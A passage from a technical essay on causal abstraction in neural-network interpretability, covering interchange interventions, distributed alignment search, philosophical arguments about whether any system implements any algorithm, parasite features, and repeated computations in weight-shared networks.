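A template can describe parts that differ slightly if it represents the differences as variables. Suppose the kth pass of a loop computes sₖ = wₖ × sₖ₋₁ + k, and the multipliers wₖ differ slightly. The passes aren't exact copies if we treat each wₖ as part of the mechanism, but if we give each wₖ its own node, it becomes an input whose value can vary while the mechanism stays the same.

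This can make repetition too easy to claim. We could give every pass an input that contains an entire program, and use "run this program" as the shared mechanism. Any two computations would then count as copies. The layers of an ordinary transformer raise the same issue in a milder form, because they follow the same formula with different weights. To say that they repeat a part, we need to specify how much may vary between copies.

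Rabel and Runge's definition allows two nodes in the same region only if their kernels are exactly the same. However, a kernel can include randomness. If the multipliers vary like independent draws from one distribution, we can build that variation into a kernel that every pass shares. If they drift steadily from one pass to the next, this doesn't work, and we have to model the drift as well.

Even a very small difference between each copy and the intended mechanism can matter if one copy feeds into the next. Suppose each pass of a loop should leave a number unchanged but instead multiplies it by 1.01. Each pass is off by only 1%, but after 100 passes the number is about 2.7 times as large as it should be. To keep the final error to about 1%, each pass would have to be accurate to about 0.01%.

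## When a neural network implements a causal graph

The parts of a trained network aren't labelled, so to claim that it repeats a step, we usually draw a small causal graph, such as a loop or a tree of comparisons, and then look for the graph's variables among the network's activations. Before asking whether the step repeats, we need to know when the small graph correctly describes the network.

Causal abstraction defines exactly when a neural network implements a causal graph. Geiger and colleagues develop the mathematics in *Causal Abstraction*, and in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* they propose the theory as an account of what it takes for any system, including a brain, to implement a computation.

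### Two maps and one equation

Let L be the network (the low-level model) and H the small graph (the high-level model). The loosest definition, exact transformation, uses two maps. One of them, τ, takes a complete list of the values in L and returns a complete list of values for H. The other, ω, takes an intervention on L and returns an intervention on H. H is an exact transformation of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

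$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}),$$

where Run gives the solution of a model. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention and run the small graph. Both routes must lead to the same values. Choosing an input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so the equation also covers ordinary runs.

The maps may be undefined for some of the network's states and interventions, but every state of H and every intervention we allow on H must be the translation of at least one in the network. If one intervention on the network extends another, its translation must extend the other's translation.

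In an exact transformation, τ can use all the activations at once, so a high-level variable doesn't have to be located anywhere in particular in the network. A constructive abstraction is stricter because it assigns each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables, with no overlap between sets, and an alignment map that computes the variable's value from that set. Some low-level variables can be left out of every set. Only hard interventions on whole sets are considered.

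### Three gates in nine neurons

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with the four-bit circuit from the comparison of behavioural and mechanistic equivalence. B₁ compares the first two bits, B₂ compares the last two, and the output C compares B₁ with B₂. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ.

The network has inputs x₁ to x₄, two rows of four neurons and one output neuron:

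- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
- g₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) and g₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂)
- g₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and g₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)
- y = ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 0.99g₃ − 0.99g₄)

We read B₁ as 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal and as 0 otherwise, and we read B₂ from h₃ and h₄ in the same way. We read C as 1 if y is 0 and as 0 if y is positive. The g neurons have no counterpart in the circuit.

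| Run | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | B₁, B₂ | g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄ | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First input, with h₁ and h₂ from the second | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The third run is an interchange intervention. Both inputs give C = 1, but the circuit predicts that C becomes 0 if we run the first input with B₁ set to its value from the second, and this is what happens in the network.

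If the weights were +0.99 instead of −0.99, y would be 1.98 on the first input, and the network would wrongly classify the two relations as different. For inputs of 0 and 1, weights of 0 would also work. The negative weights help when other numbers stand for the objects, because two unequal pairs can then have different gaps. With the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 7), the gaps are 2 and 5, and g₁ + g₂ is 3. Subtracting 0.99 × 7 brings the total below 0, so y is 0 and the network correctly classifies both pairs as unequal.

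The alignment maps must be undefined for some activations. Suppose we run the input (1, 0, 0, 0) and set both h₁ and h₂ to 1. They are equal, so we would read B₁ as 1, and the circuit predicts C = 1. But y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, so C is 0. No input makes h₁ and h₂ both positive, so we define the maps only for activations that occur on some input. Interchange interventions always stay within this limit, and the abstraction is exact for them. It does not cover states like the one in this example.

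There are 16 inputs, 256 ways to patch B₁ from one input into another, 256 ways to patch B₂, and 4,096 ways to patch both from separate inputs. The network agrees with the circuit in all 4,624 cases, because the output depends only on h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄, and each sum is always 0 or 1.

### A simplification that fails

Every alignment combines three operations. Here we drop the g neurons, merge h₁ and h₂ into one variable, and then merge that variable's values (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both mean "different". These operations don't guarantee that the resulting graph is an abstraction.

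The network from the background section returns the larger of two positive numbers by computing half the sum of h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂). We might describe it as checking which input is larger and passing that input on. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues derive this description with the three operations and call it a constructive abstraction, but an interchange intervention rules it out. On the inputs 9 and 6, h₁ is 3 and h₂ is 0, which means "the first input is larger". If we patch these values into a run on 3 and 5, the description predicts an output of 3, but the network returns (3 + 0 + 8)/2 = 5.5.

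A better description has a variable for the gap between the inputs, G = h₁ + h₂, and gives the output as (x₁ + x₂ + G)/2. It predicts 5.5 and is correct for every value of h₁ and h₂. The network adds half the gap to the average of the inputs and does not select either one.

### Variables that share neurons

In trained networks, a variable is usually spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps to carry several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with a network that computes "P and Q". Its inputs are 1 for true and 0 for false, and it has two neurons:

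- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output is true if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. This happens only when both inputs are 1, which makes the sum 1.88.

Suppose we think h₁ carries P and h₂ carries Q. On the input (0, 1), h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. We patch in h₁ from the input (1, 1), where it is 0.60. P and Q should now both be true, but the sum is only 1.54, so the output is false.

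The weights rotate the inputs by 20°, so we can recover P and Q by rotating back. If we patch only the first rotated coordinate and then return to the original neurons, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ becomes 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the output is true, as predicted.

A translation rewrites a model in new variables without losing information, as this rotation does. H is an abstraction under translation of L if H is a constructive abstraction of some translation of L. Geiger and colleagues define implementation this way. Whether a network implements an algorithm then depends on which translations we allow, and if we allow all of them, almost any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it.

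For a rotation R, the patched activations are

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\left(P_0\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P_1\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\right),$$

where the base is the input we run and the source is the input we patch from. P₁ keeps the coordinates that carry the chosen variable, and P₀ keeps all the others. The neurons still depend on the base input through P₀, so this is a soft intervention on them.

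### Scoring a partial match

Networks trained on realistic tasks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers measure how closely they match. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, the interventions change nothing, and IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

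*Causal Abstraction* also describes a handmade network that compares pairs of shapes. With only three shapes, there are 531,441 ways to patch both comparisons at once, so larger studies have to sample the possible patches. Asiaee points out that the score is then an average over a particular choice of inputs and interventions. For example, patching half the variables at a time tests a different claim from patching a tenth of them. A general statistical bound requires about 18,400 random interventions to estimate the score to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Asiaee's methods for cases where results vary little needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions.

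IIA compares only outputs, a more basic limit that *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) also notes. Take a network with one input bit X, where A and B each copy X, and Y is 1 if an odd number of X, A and B are 1. Suppose we hypothesize that the network is a chain in which A copies X, B copies A, and Y copies B. If X is 0 and we patch A to 1, Y becomes 1, as the chain predicts. The chain is also right if we patch B to 1 instead, or if X is 1 and we patch either variable to 0. IIA is therefore 100% for patches to a single variable. But B doesn't copy A, as we can see by reading B after patching A. The chain also fails if we patch both variables. When X is 0, patching A to 1 and B to 0 gives Y = 1, but the chain predicts 0.

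*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than thirty measures on ten systems with agreed explanations and deliberately broken versions of those explanations. Only causal measures reliably separated the valid explanations from the broken ones, and only if they included interventions on variables that the explanation left out. Those interventions need care because they can make a correct circuit look wrong. In the handmade network, overwriting the g neurons can change the output because B₁ and B₂ act through them. Grouping the g neurons with y in the set for C avoids this problem.

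### Path patching and causal scrubbing

Path patching, another common test that fits the same scheme, follows a variable's influence along only some of its routes. *Causal Abstraction* treats it as a recursive interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it takes in a run that is itself patched. In the handmade network, B₁ can affect y through g₁ and g₂ or through g₃. If we copy only g₁ and g₂ from the patched run in the table into an ordinary run on (1, 0, 0, 1), the total is 1 − 1.98, so y is still 0. If we copy only g₃, y also stays 0. Both routes have to change together to flip the output, and the circuit doesn't show this because it has no variables for the separate routes.

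Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests predictions that nothing will change. It replaces activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis, and checks whether the network still performs as well. For example, the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give B₁ = 0, so swapping their values of h₁ and h₂ should not affect y. An interchange intervention can also use inputs that give B₁ different values, which tests whether the output changes in the way the hypothesis predicts.

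### Searching for the variables

To run any of these tests on a trained network, we must first find the variables. Trying every set of neurons is impractical even for small networks, since there are about 601 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32. It would also miss a rotated variable, which doesn't match any set of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns the rotation R. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts R in small steps, as in ordinary training, until the outputs after patching match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

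The researchers tried the method on the same task as the circuit, with arbitrary objects, each a random vector, in place of bits. Psychologists use this task, called hierarchical equality, to study how children and animals reason about relations. The researchers trained a three-layer ReLU network on 1.92 million examples, and it then answered correctly every time, including on vectors that were not in its training data. For each proposed algorithm, they trained a rotation on 640,000 interchange examples. They compared the circuit with two alternatives. One computes only the left pair's relation before the final step, and the other only stores the first object until then. Half the correct answers were "true", so guessing scores 0.50.

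| Proposed intermediate variables | Best DAS score in layer 1 | Search over groups of neurons | Neurons closest to the learned rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The high score for the left equality alone is consistent with the circuit, because computing only that equality first is the same algorithm with the right comparison moved into the final step. In layer 2, the best score for both equalities is only 0.67, perhaps because the network has already begun to combine them.

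The perfect score comes from a layer of 16 neurons in which each equality has eight dimensions, which fills the layer. With two dimensions each, the score is still 0.97. These scores are the best of three attempts, measured on the examples used to learn the rotation. Even so, a rotation of 32 neurons has only 1,024 entries, so it could hardly have memorised 640,000 examples.

A flexible search might also find structure that has nothing to do with how the network works. Geiger and colleagues tested this by running DAS on random, untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS couldn't raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers. A high score from a very wide layer is therefore weaker evidence that the network implements the graph.

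They also examined what the variables contained. In BERT, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they found a perfect match for a variable representing whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". But using a second rotation inside that variable's subspace, they also found the identity of one of the words, with a score of 0.98. The subspace was storing the two words, and later layers could compute the relation. In the equality network, the same check for the first object scored only 0.51, so that network had computed the relation and discarded the objects.

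A low DAS score doesn't show that a variable is absent. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's size. The rotation that DAS learns can't separate symbols stored this way.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made DAS faster for large language models by also learning how many dimensions each variable needs. It found two true-or-false variables in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, when the model judged whether a price lay between two numbers. In 2025, Huang and colleagues showed that variables like these help predict a language model's behaviour on new versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira. According to Geiger and colleagues, the model tends to succeed when it matches the new input to an algorithm it already has. *Arithmetic in the Wild*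 (2026) applied DAS to Llama and found that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition to answer questions about cyclic concepts.

### Are the comparisons copies?

These tests don't show whether an algorithm's parts repeat inside the network. If the circuit is an abstraction of a network, each gate has the right truth table in the network when we read its inputs and output through their alignment maps. But the left and right comparisons have separate maps. In the equality experiment, the researchers always swapped left with left and right with right, so the network would have scored just as well if it had used unrelated methods for the two comparisons.

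We can build a network like this by changing two neurons in the handmade one:

- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ + x₄ − 1)
- h₄ = ReLU(1 − x₃ − x₄)

Now h₃ is 1 if the last two bits are both 1, and h₄ is 1 if they are both 0. The g neurons use 1 − h₃ − h₄ in place of h₃ + h₄. This network measures a difference in the first pair but detects two special cases in the second. It still passes all 4,624 interchange tests.

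One way to detect the change is to require a single alignment map that fits both places. Equal activations mean "same" in both pairs of neurons in the original network, but in the altered network they mean "same" in the first pair and "different" in the second.

We can also move activations from one copy to the other. We run the network on the input (1, 0, 1, 0), for which C is 1, but replace the values of h₃ and h₄ with those of h₁ and h₂ on the input (1, 1, 0, 0). This should set B₂ to "same" and C to 0. The original network does this, with y = 0.01. In the altered network, h₃ and h₄ were already 0, so the replacement changes nothing and C stays at 1.

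This version of the test is too strict for trained networks, because two copies of a mechanism can store their results in different directions. In a fairer test, we learn one translation between the two places from some of the inputs and test it on the others. But the altered network passes this test, because every prediction is correct if we set h₃ to 1 − h₁ − h₂ and h₄ to 0 whenever we move a result. Moving results therefore shows that two places carry the same variable, but not that they compute it in the same way.

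To distinguish the methods, we have to examine the steps within each comparison or use inputs on which the methods give different results. On (1, 1, 2, 0), the original network correctly classifies the first pair as equal and the second as unequal, and C is 0. The altered network has h₃ = 1, so it incorrectly classifies 2 and 0 as equal bits, and C is 1.

Researchers have tried several tests of this kind. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) moves a count from one step of a sequence to a different step of another sequence. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, so its steps are copies by design, but it could still store the count differently at different steps. Patching a rotated subspace transferred the count better than patching single neurons. *Model Alignment Search* learns linear maps that carry a count between networks trained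 from different random starting points. The same technique could translate between two places in one network.

*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) considers text in which many sources share a mechanism, such as the function x² written in Python and in C. A model can represent the function separately for each language or once for all of them. Both support the same predictions, but with K languages the second needs one copy instead of K. In one experiment, the researchers blocked attention to the first 36 tokens, so each model had to rely on four blank tokens that were the same in every context. A model with dense attention predicted the text about as well as the others but reused functions much less at the blank tokens.

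In an earlier experiment, *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020) looked for shared weights by training networks to compute two sums at once, a + b and c + d, both modulo 100 and with separate input and output units. The two additions used largely independent weights, even though the task was the same. This rules out a single adder that serves both sums, but the networks could still have learned two copies of one adder. In the original handmade network, for example, the two comparisons use separate weights with the same values.

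Recent work on compositional models, which build a system from components and the connections between them, asks abstraction to match mechanisms as well as interventions. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, define a stronger form of constructive abstraction that assigns each high-level mechanism a particular diagram of low-level ones. If c is the mechanism and π(c) is its diagram, then

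$$c \circ \tau = \tau \circ \pi(c).$$

Translating the inputs and then applying c must give the same result as running the diagram and then translating its output. This checks each mechanism separately, whereas an interchange score can miss two errors that cancel out, as in the false chain of copies. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often this stronger condition holds in practice.

Their condition still allows the two comparisons to have different diagrams, because a causal model treats each variable's mechanism as a separate component. If we declared the comparisons to be two uses of one component, π would have to give them the same diagram. The original handmade network meets this requirement, but the altered one doesn't. Even in the original network, the third gate can't be a third use of this component, because its inputs are two pairs of neurons instead of two single numbers.

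## Whether every network implements every algorithm

The tests in the previous section depend on an alignment map, which computes the value of each variable from a network's activations. A sufficiently flexible map can match almost any algorithm for a task to almost any network that solves that task. Philosophers raised an earlier form of this problem when they asked whether a rock could run a program.

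### Rocks, walls and clocks

A finite-state automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current one. As Shagrir explains in *computation implementation cognition*, Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock. The argument rests on three premises:

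- A system implements an automaton if we can match its physical states to the automaton's states so that they occur in the right order.
- An open system is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because outside influences keep changing it.
- Any collection of physical states can count as one state of the automaton.

Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through the physical states p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄. If A means "p₁ or p₃" and B means "p₂ or p₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. We could match the rock to any other sequence in the same way.

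In 1992 the philosopher John Searle argued that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must have the program's structure. *Searle's Argument*, a course page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains how he extends this to the brain. He reasons that because a program can run on many kinds of hardware, it can run on anything, so anything can count as manipulating symbols by rules. He concludes that symbol manipulation is not intrinsic to physics, and that the brain is a computer only if someone chooses to see it as one. The weak point is the step from "many kinds of hardware" to "anything", since locks can be made from brass, steel or plastic, yet not everything is a lock.

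Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, rejects Putnam's argument but agrees that it shows the need for a better account of implementation. Putnam's matching covers only what the rock actually did, while an automaton's rule also covers states the automaton didn't enter. If someone had warmed the rock slightly, it might have entered a physical state that belongs to neither A nor B.

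Requiring the right counterfactuals is not enough, though. Suppose a system contains a clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it. Each combination of dial position and time is a different physical state. If each dial position stands for one starting state of an automaton, we can match every combination to the state the automaton would have reached from that start by that time. The match is correct for every starting state, although the system does nothing but keep time. If the system also records its inputs, we can do the same for automata with inputs.

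Chalmers's solution is the combinatorial state automaton, whose state is a list of components instead of a single item. A physical system implements one only if it has a separate part for each component and the parts affect one another as the components' rules require. In the loop that sums the numbers from 1 to n, the components are the count, which is the last number added, and the sum so far. If we overwrite the sum, the next sum must change to match, while the count continues as before. The clock and dial fail this test because no part of them holds the sum separately from the count.

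In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues that, for a limited time, every open system goes through the same states as an automaton running a given program on a given input. This claim is weaker than Putnam's. It may matter for theories of consciousness, which are Bishop's concern, but it doesn't imply that a rock implements an algorithm, because it covers only one run.

### A theorem about neural networks

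Chalmers's condition leaves open what counts as a separate part. If each part has to be a different set of neurons, we can't find variables like the P and Q that we recovered by rotation. If a part can be any function of a whole layer, the old problem returns. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
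- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- For every layer and every possible output, some activations in that layer make the network give that output.
- The network has room for the algorithm, with at least one neuron for each variable, in the right order, and one to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has an invertible alignment map under which the network agrees with the algorithm after every interchange intervention. Most of the assumptions are mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, if its activations are exact real numbers.

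We can see how such a map works in the arithmetic example from the background section, where A = X + 2, B = 3 × X and Y = A × B. A network can compute Y without adding 2 to X. Suppose X is a positive whole number, and the network has two hidden units, h₁ = X and h₂ = 0, and outputs 3h₁² + 6h₁ + h₂.

To find A in this network, we describe each hidden state by a pair (a, b), with both numbers equal to X, and read A as a + 2. If we patch A from a run on 8 into a run on 4, the pair becomes (8, 4). No input produces this pair, so we are free to choose the activations it stands for. The algorithm predicts 10 × 12 = 120, and we get this output by choosing h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 48. The general rule is

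$$h_1 = b, \qquad h_2 = 3b(a-b).$$

On an ordinary run a equals b, so h₂ is 0, as it should be. After any patch the output is 3b(a + 2), as the algorithm predicts. The network passes every interchange test for A, but only because the map itself multiplies a by b, and no linear map would make it pass.

The general proof uses the same freedom, one layer at a time. A layer can reach only countably many states, while a single coordinate has uncountably many possible values, so the map can ensure that no two reachable states share a number in any coordinate. Each variable gets one coordinate, and at least one coordinate is left over. The number in a variable's coordinate therefore determines the input and any earlier interventions, and hence the variable's value.

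An interchange intervention mixes serial numbers from different runs. The mixture still determines what the algorithm would output, so the map sends it to unused activations from which the remaining layers produce that output. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Because the network is continuous, nearby activations give the same output, so there are enough for every mixture.

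A map like this resembles Block's lookup table because it contains the algorithm's answer to every combination of runs. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to give each answer. If the maps are unrestricted, saying that a network implements an algorithm adds almost nothing to saying that it solves the task.

### Which maps training can find

The theorem shows only that a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would find one. They compared linear maps with reversible neural networks, which are non-linear but can be run backwards exactly. On the hierarchical equality task from the previous section, the linear maps' scores fell in the third layer, while the reversible networks scored almost perfectly in all three.

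The experiments also used Pythia, a family of language models, with sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a pen. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence. Only the two larger models tested, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned this task.

| Network | Proposed variables | Interchange accuracy with non-linear maps |
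|---|---|---|
| Trained equality network | Both equalities, or the left one only | Almost 100% |
| Trained equality network | Identity of the first object | About 50%, the same as guessing |
| Untrained equality network | Both equalities | Over 80% at best |
| Untrained Pythia, all four sizes | Order of the names | 100% |
| Untrained Pythia, tested on new names | Order of the names | Failed |
| Trained Pythia, tested on new names | Order of the names | 100% |

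The untrained networks don't solve their tasks, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They can still score highly because a patch between two different sentences usually creates a state that no sentence produces. The map can send this state to the right answer even if the model's ordinary answers are wrong.

In their discussion of the theorem, Geiger and colleagues write that reversible networks couldn't learn the required maps. The experiments support this only for the algorithm that stores the first object. The map for that algorithm could memorise 1,000 training examples, scoring over 0.99 on them, but when trained on 1.28 million it scored no more than 0.55 even on those training examples.

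The information about the first object was still in the network, since 1.28 million random inputs all gave different activations. But the activations for inputs with the same two equalities could be as little as about 0.0006 apart in the first layer. A map would have to magnify these differences, and Sutter and colleagues think theirs lacked the capacity to do so.

In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained two networks to use different algorithms for the same task, which was to say whether x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄, or x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆. One algorithm works out each half separately, so it compares x₃ with x₄ twice. The other compares them once and then checks whether either remaining pair is equal. In the second layer, linear maps scored perfectly for the algorithm a network had learned and only about 0.75 or 0.65 for the other. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly for both, so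 their scores didn't show whether a network compared x₃ with x₄ once or twice.

### Testing the map on new inputs

Testing a map on cases that it didn't learn from can rule out lookup tables. This worked when the new sentences contained new names, as the table shows. It didn't work when the names were familiar, because the maps for untrained models still scored 100%. The test cases therefore have to be new in a way that makes no difference to the algorithm.

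Even then, testing on new names limits only which maps training can find from a sample. The theorem covers all inputs at once, so a perfect map exists for the new names too. Success on new names is still good evidence that a trained network's map relies on something the network learned, since the same method failed on an untrained network.

### Allowing only linear maps

Restricting the maps to linear ones blocks the proof, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, so we may miss variables stored in another way. If we allow non-linear maps, we have no principled way to decide how complex they may be. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who train probes, small models that predict a variable from activations, argued over the same trade-off without settling it.

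One reason to prefer linear maps is that each layer begins by adding up weighted activations, so later layers can easily use information stored linearly. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linearly stored variables in tasks from arithmetic to factual recall. The largest Pythia model began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance, while the most complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training.

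The evidence against linear encoding is harder to judge. The small recurrent networks in the previous section are a clear exception, because they store a symbol's position in a vector's size. Other studies found that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. These findings mainly show that some variables need more than one dimension, since a circle lies in a plane that a linear map can pick out.

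The choice of variable can also affect whether an encoding is linear. Researchers first thought that a model trained on the board game Othello stored the board non-linearly, but others found a linear encoding when they described the pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable that only a non-linear map can find. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) see growing evidence of non-linear encoding, but their main finding is that linear maps can also give misleading results.

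### Spurious pathways

Suppose one direction in a language model's activations holds the gender of a sentence's subject, and another controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. English verbs don't depend on gender. Let g, the value along the first direction, be 2 for a woman and −2 for a man. Let n, the value along the second, be −1, because all the subjects are singular, and suppose the model writes a plural verb if n is positive.

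We rotate the activations by 45° and patch the coordinate (g + n)/√2 from a sentence about a woman into one about a man. This raises both g and n by 2, so n becomes 1 and the verb becomes plural. The opposite patch lowers n to −3, and the verb stays singular. Based on these patches, the model appears to use singular verbs for men and plural verbs for women.

Sutter and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. The map joins a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that a linear map can do this whenever the model has a suitable steering direction and the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group.

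They found the gender rule in a Pythia model with a billion parameters, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. We can reject this rule without looking inside the model, because the model doesn't write "the woman are". Their other example is harder to reject, because the model's behaviour fits the proposed algorithm.

The language model Llama 3.1-8B gets 99.1% of two-digit additions right, and other researchers had suggested that it has a variable for carrying the 1. If so, patching "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations didn't reveal this variable, but the slightly more flexible maps did, and they worked on held-out sums. Testing on new inputs therefore may not expose a parasite.

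Two further checks gave evidence that the model doesn't use the carry variable. First, the researchers moved the activations within the two dimensions that the map had found. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer by 10, whereas the corresponding directions for ordinary subject-verb agreement lined up. Second, removing both dimensions left the model's accuracy at 98.8%, although almost half of all pairs of final digits require a carry. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this evidence is strong but not conclusive.

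The definition of a parasite requires the two directions to be causally independent, but Sutter and colleagues do not fully define causal independence. In the gender example, we rely on our knowledge of English grammar to judge it. For an unfamiliar task, we may not know which quantities should be unrelated, so it is safer to check both that patching a variable has the predicted effect and that removing it harms the network's performance.

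### Implementing without explaining

Geiger and colleagues accept that every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task if we put no limit on the maps between them. They think this minimal notion of implementation is useful because the map lets us control the network by setting the algorithm's variables one at a time. Whether the algorithm also explains the network's behaviour is a separate question that depends on what we want to know, which is usually what the network will do in new situations.

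They compare the theorem to older results that any system which regulates its surroundings well must contain a model of them. Those results are welcome despite not restricting how we read the model from the system. They also consider limiting the maps to natural parts of the network, but point out that we can't justify this limit by control alone.

Under this position, "implements" no longer separates the cases we care about. The network that computes 3X² + 6X implements A = X + 2 as fully as a network that adds 2. The control is also less useful than it sounds, because setting A in the first network requires the correction 3b(a − b), so we have to compute part of the algorithm ourselves.

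### More than one description

Several algorithms can fit one system even if the maps are simple. For example, suppose a gate with the signals 0, 1 and 2 outputs 2 if both inputs are 2, 0 if both are 0, and 1 otherwise. If we read 2 as true and the lower signals as false, the gate computes "and". If we read 0 as false and the higher signals as true, it computes "or". Shagrir asks whether any theory of implementation can rule out one system implementing different computations at once.

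In 2025 Méloux and colleagues showed that explanations of neural networks have this problem too. They found that one circuit, meaning the part of a network behind some behaviour, can fit several algorithms, and that one algorithm can fit several circuits, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026).

Some of these descriptions are compatible. The "and" and "or" descriptions, for example, group the gate's signals differently, and both are correct. It is harder to choose between algorithms that have different steps and each pass with a separate map, like the two ways of comparing x₃ with x₄. For that we need evidence beyond the interchange scores, such as how complex each map is or what happens when we remove a variable.

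Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks share an algorithm, without identifying it. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network that should keep its algorithm, and check whether the variants' activations resemble one network more than the other.

The method was tested on networks that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the hand-written algorithms sort the list and two count duplicates. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, on a scale where 1 means the activations don't distinguish the networks. However, the method compares activations by linear maps, so the question of how networks store information still applies.

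### One map for every copy

Repeated structure might narrow the choice of algorithm. The proof of the theorem uses a separate map for each layer. If an algorithm repeats a step, we can require the same map for every copy of that step. This requirement alone probably wouldn't defeat the construction, since one table can hold entries for all the copies as long as their activations differ. But it allows a stricter test, in which we learn the map on some copies and apply it unchanged to the rest, for which a table would have no entries.

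Long addition would suit this test because every column repeats the same step. In 95 + 7, the ones column carries 1, which makes the tens column carry as well. If we set the first carry to 0, the answer should fall from 102 to 92. A parasite that subtracts 10 from the answer would have the same effect, so we can also use the same map to check that the second carry changes from 1 to 0. We would need to repeat the experiment on an untrained network of the same design. If a map learned on some of its columns also worked on the others, requiring a single map would not have narrowed the choice.

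## Shared weights and repeated steps in looped networks

In a network that has learned long addition, we would have to search for the repeated columns, because training determines whether they exist and where they are. Other repetition is built into the architecture. With weight sharing, a network uses the same weights in several places, so its causal graph contains copies before training begins.

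### Where the design makes copies

Image classifiers often slide a small filter across the picture. In one dimension, a filter might compute yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) at every position i, which detects where the brightness rises. On the pixel values 2, 2, 7 and 7, it gives 0, 5 and 0. This operation, called a convolution, uses a copy of the same mechanism at each position.

A transformer layer likewise uses the same weights at every token position. The copies of its MLP don't affect one another, so we could draw them inside a plate. The attention part needs a template, because position 5 has five parents in the layer below and position 6 has six.

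When a language model writes text, the causal graph also contains a copy of the whole network for each new token. In the usual design, activations at earlier positions don't depend on later tokens, so each forward pass would recompute many of the same values if none were stored. Software normally stores the ones it will need, which merges duplicate nodes, as storing results does in the Fibonacci program.

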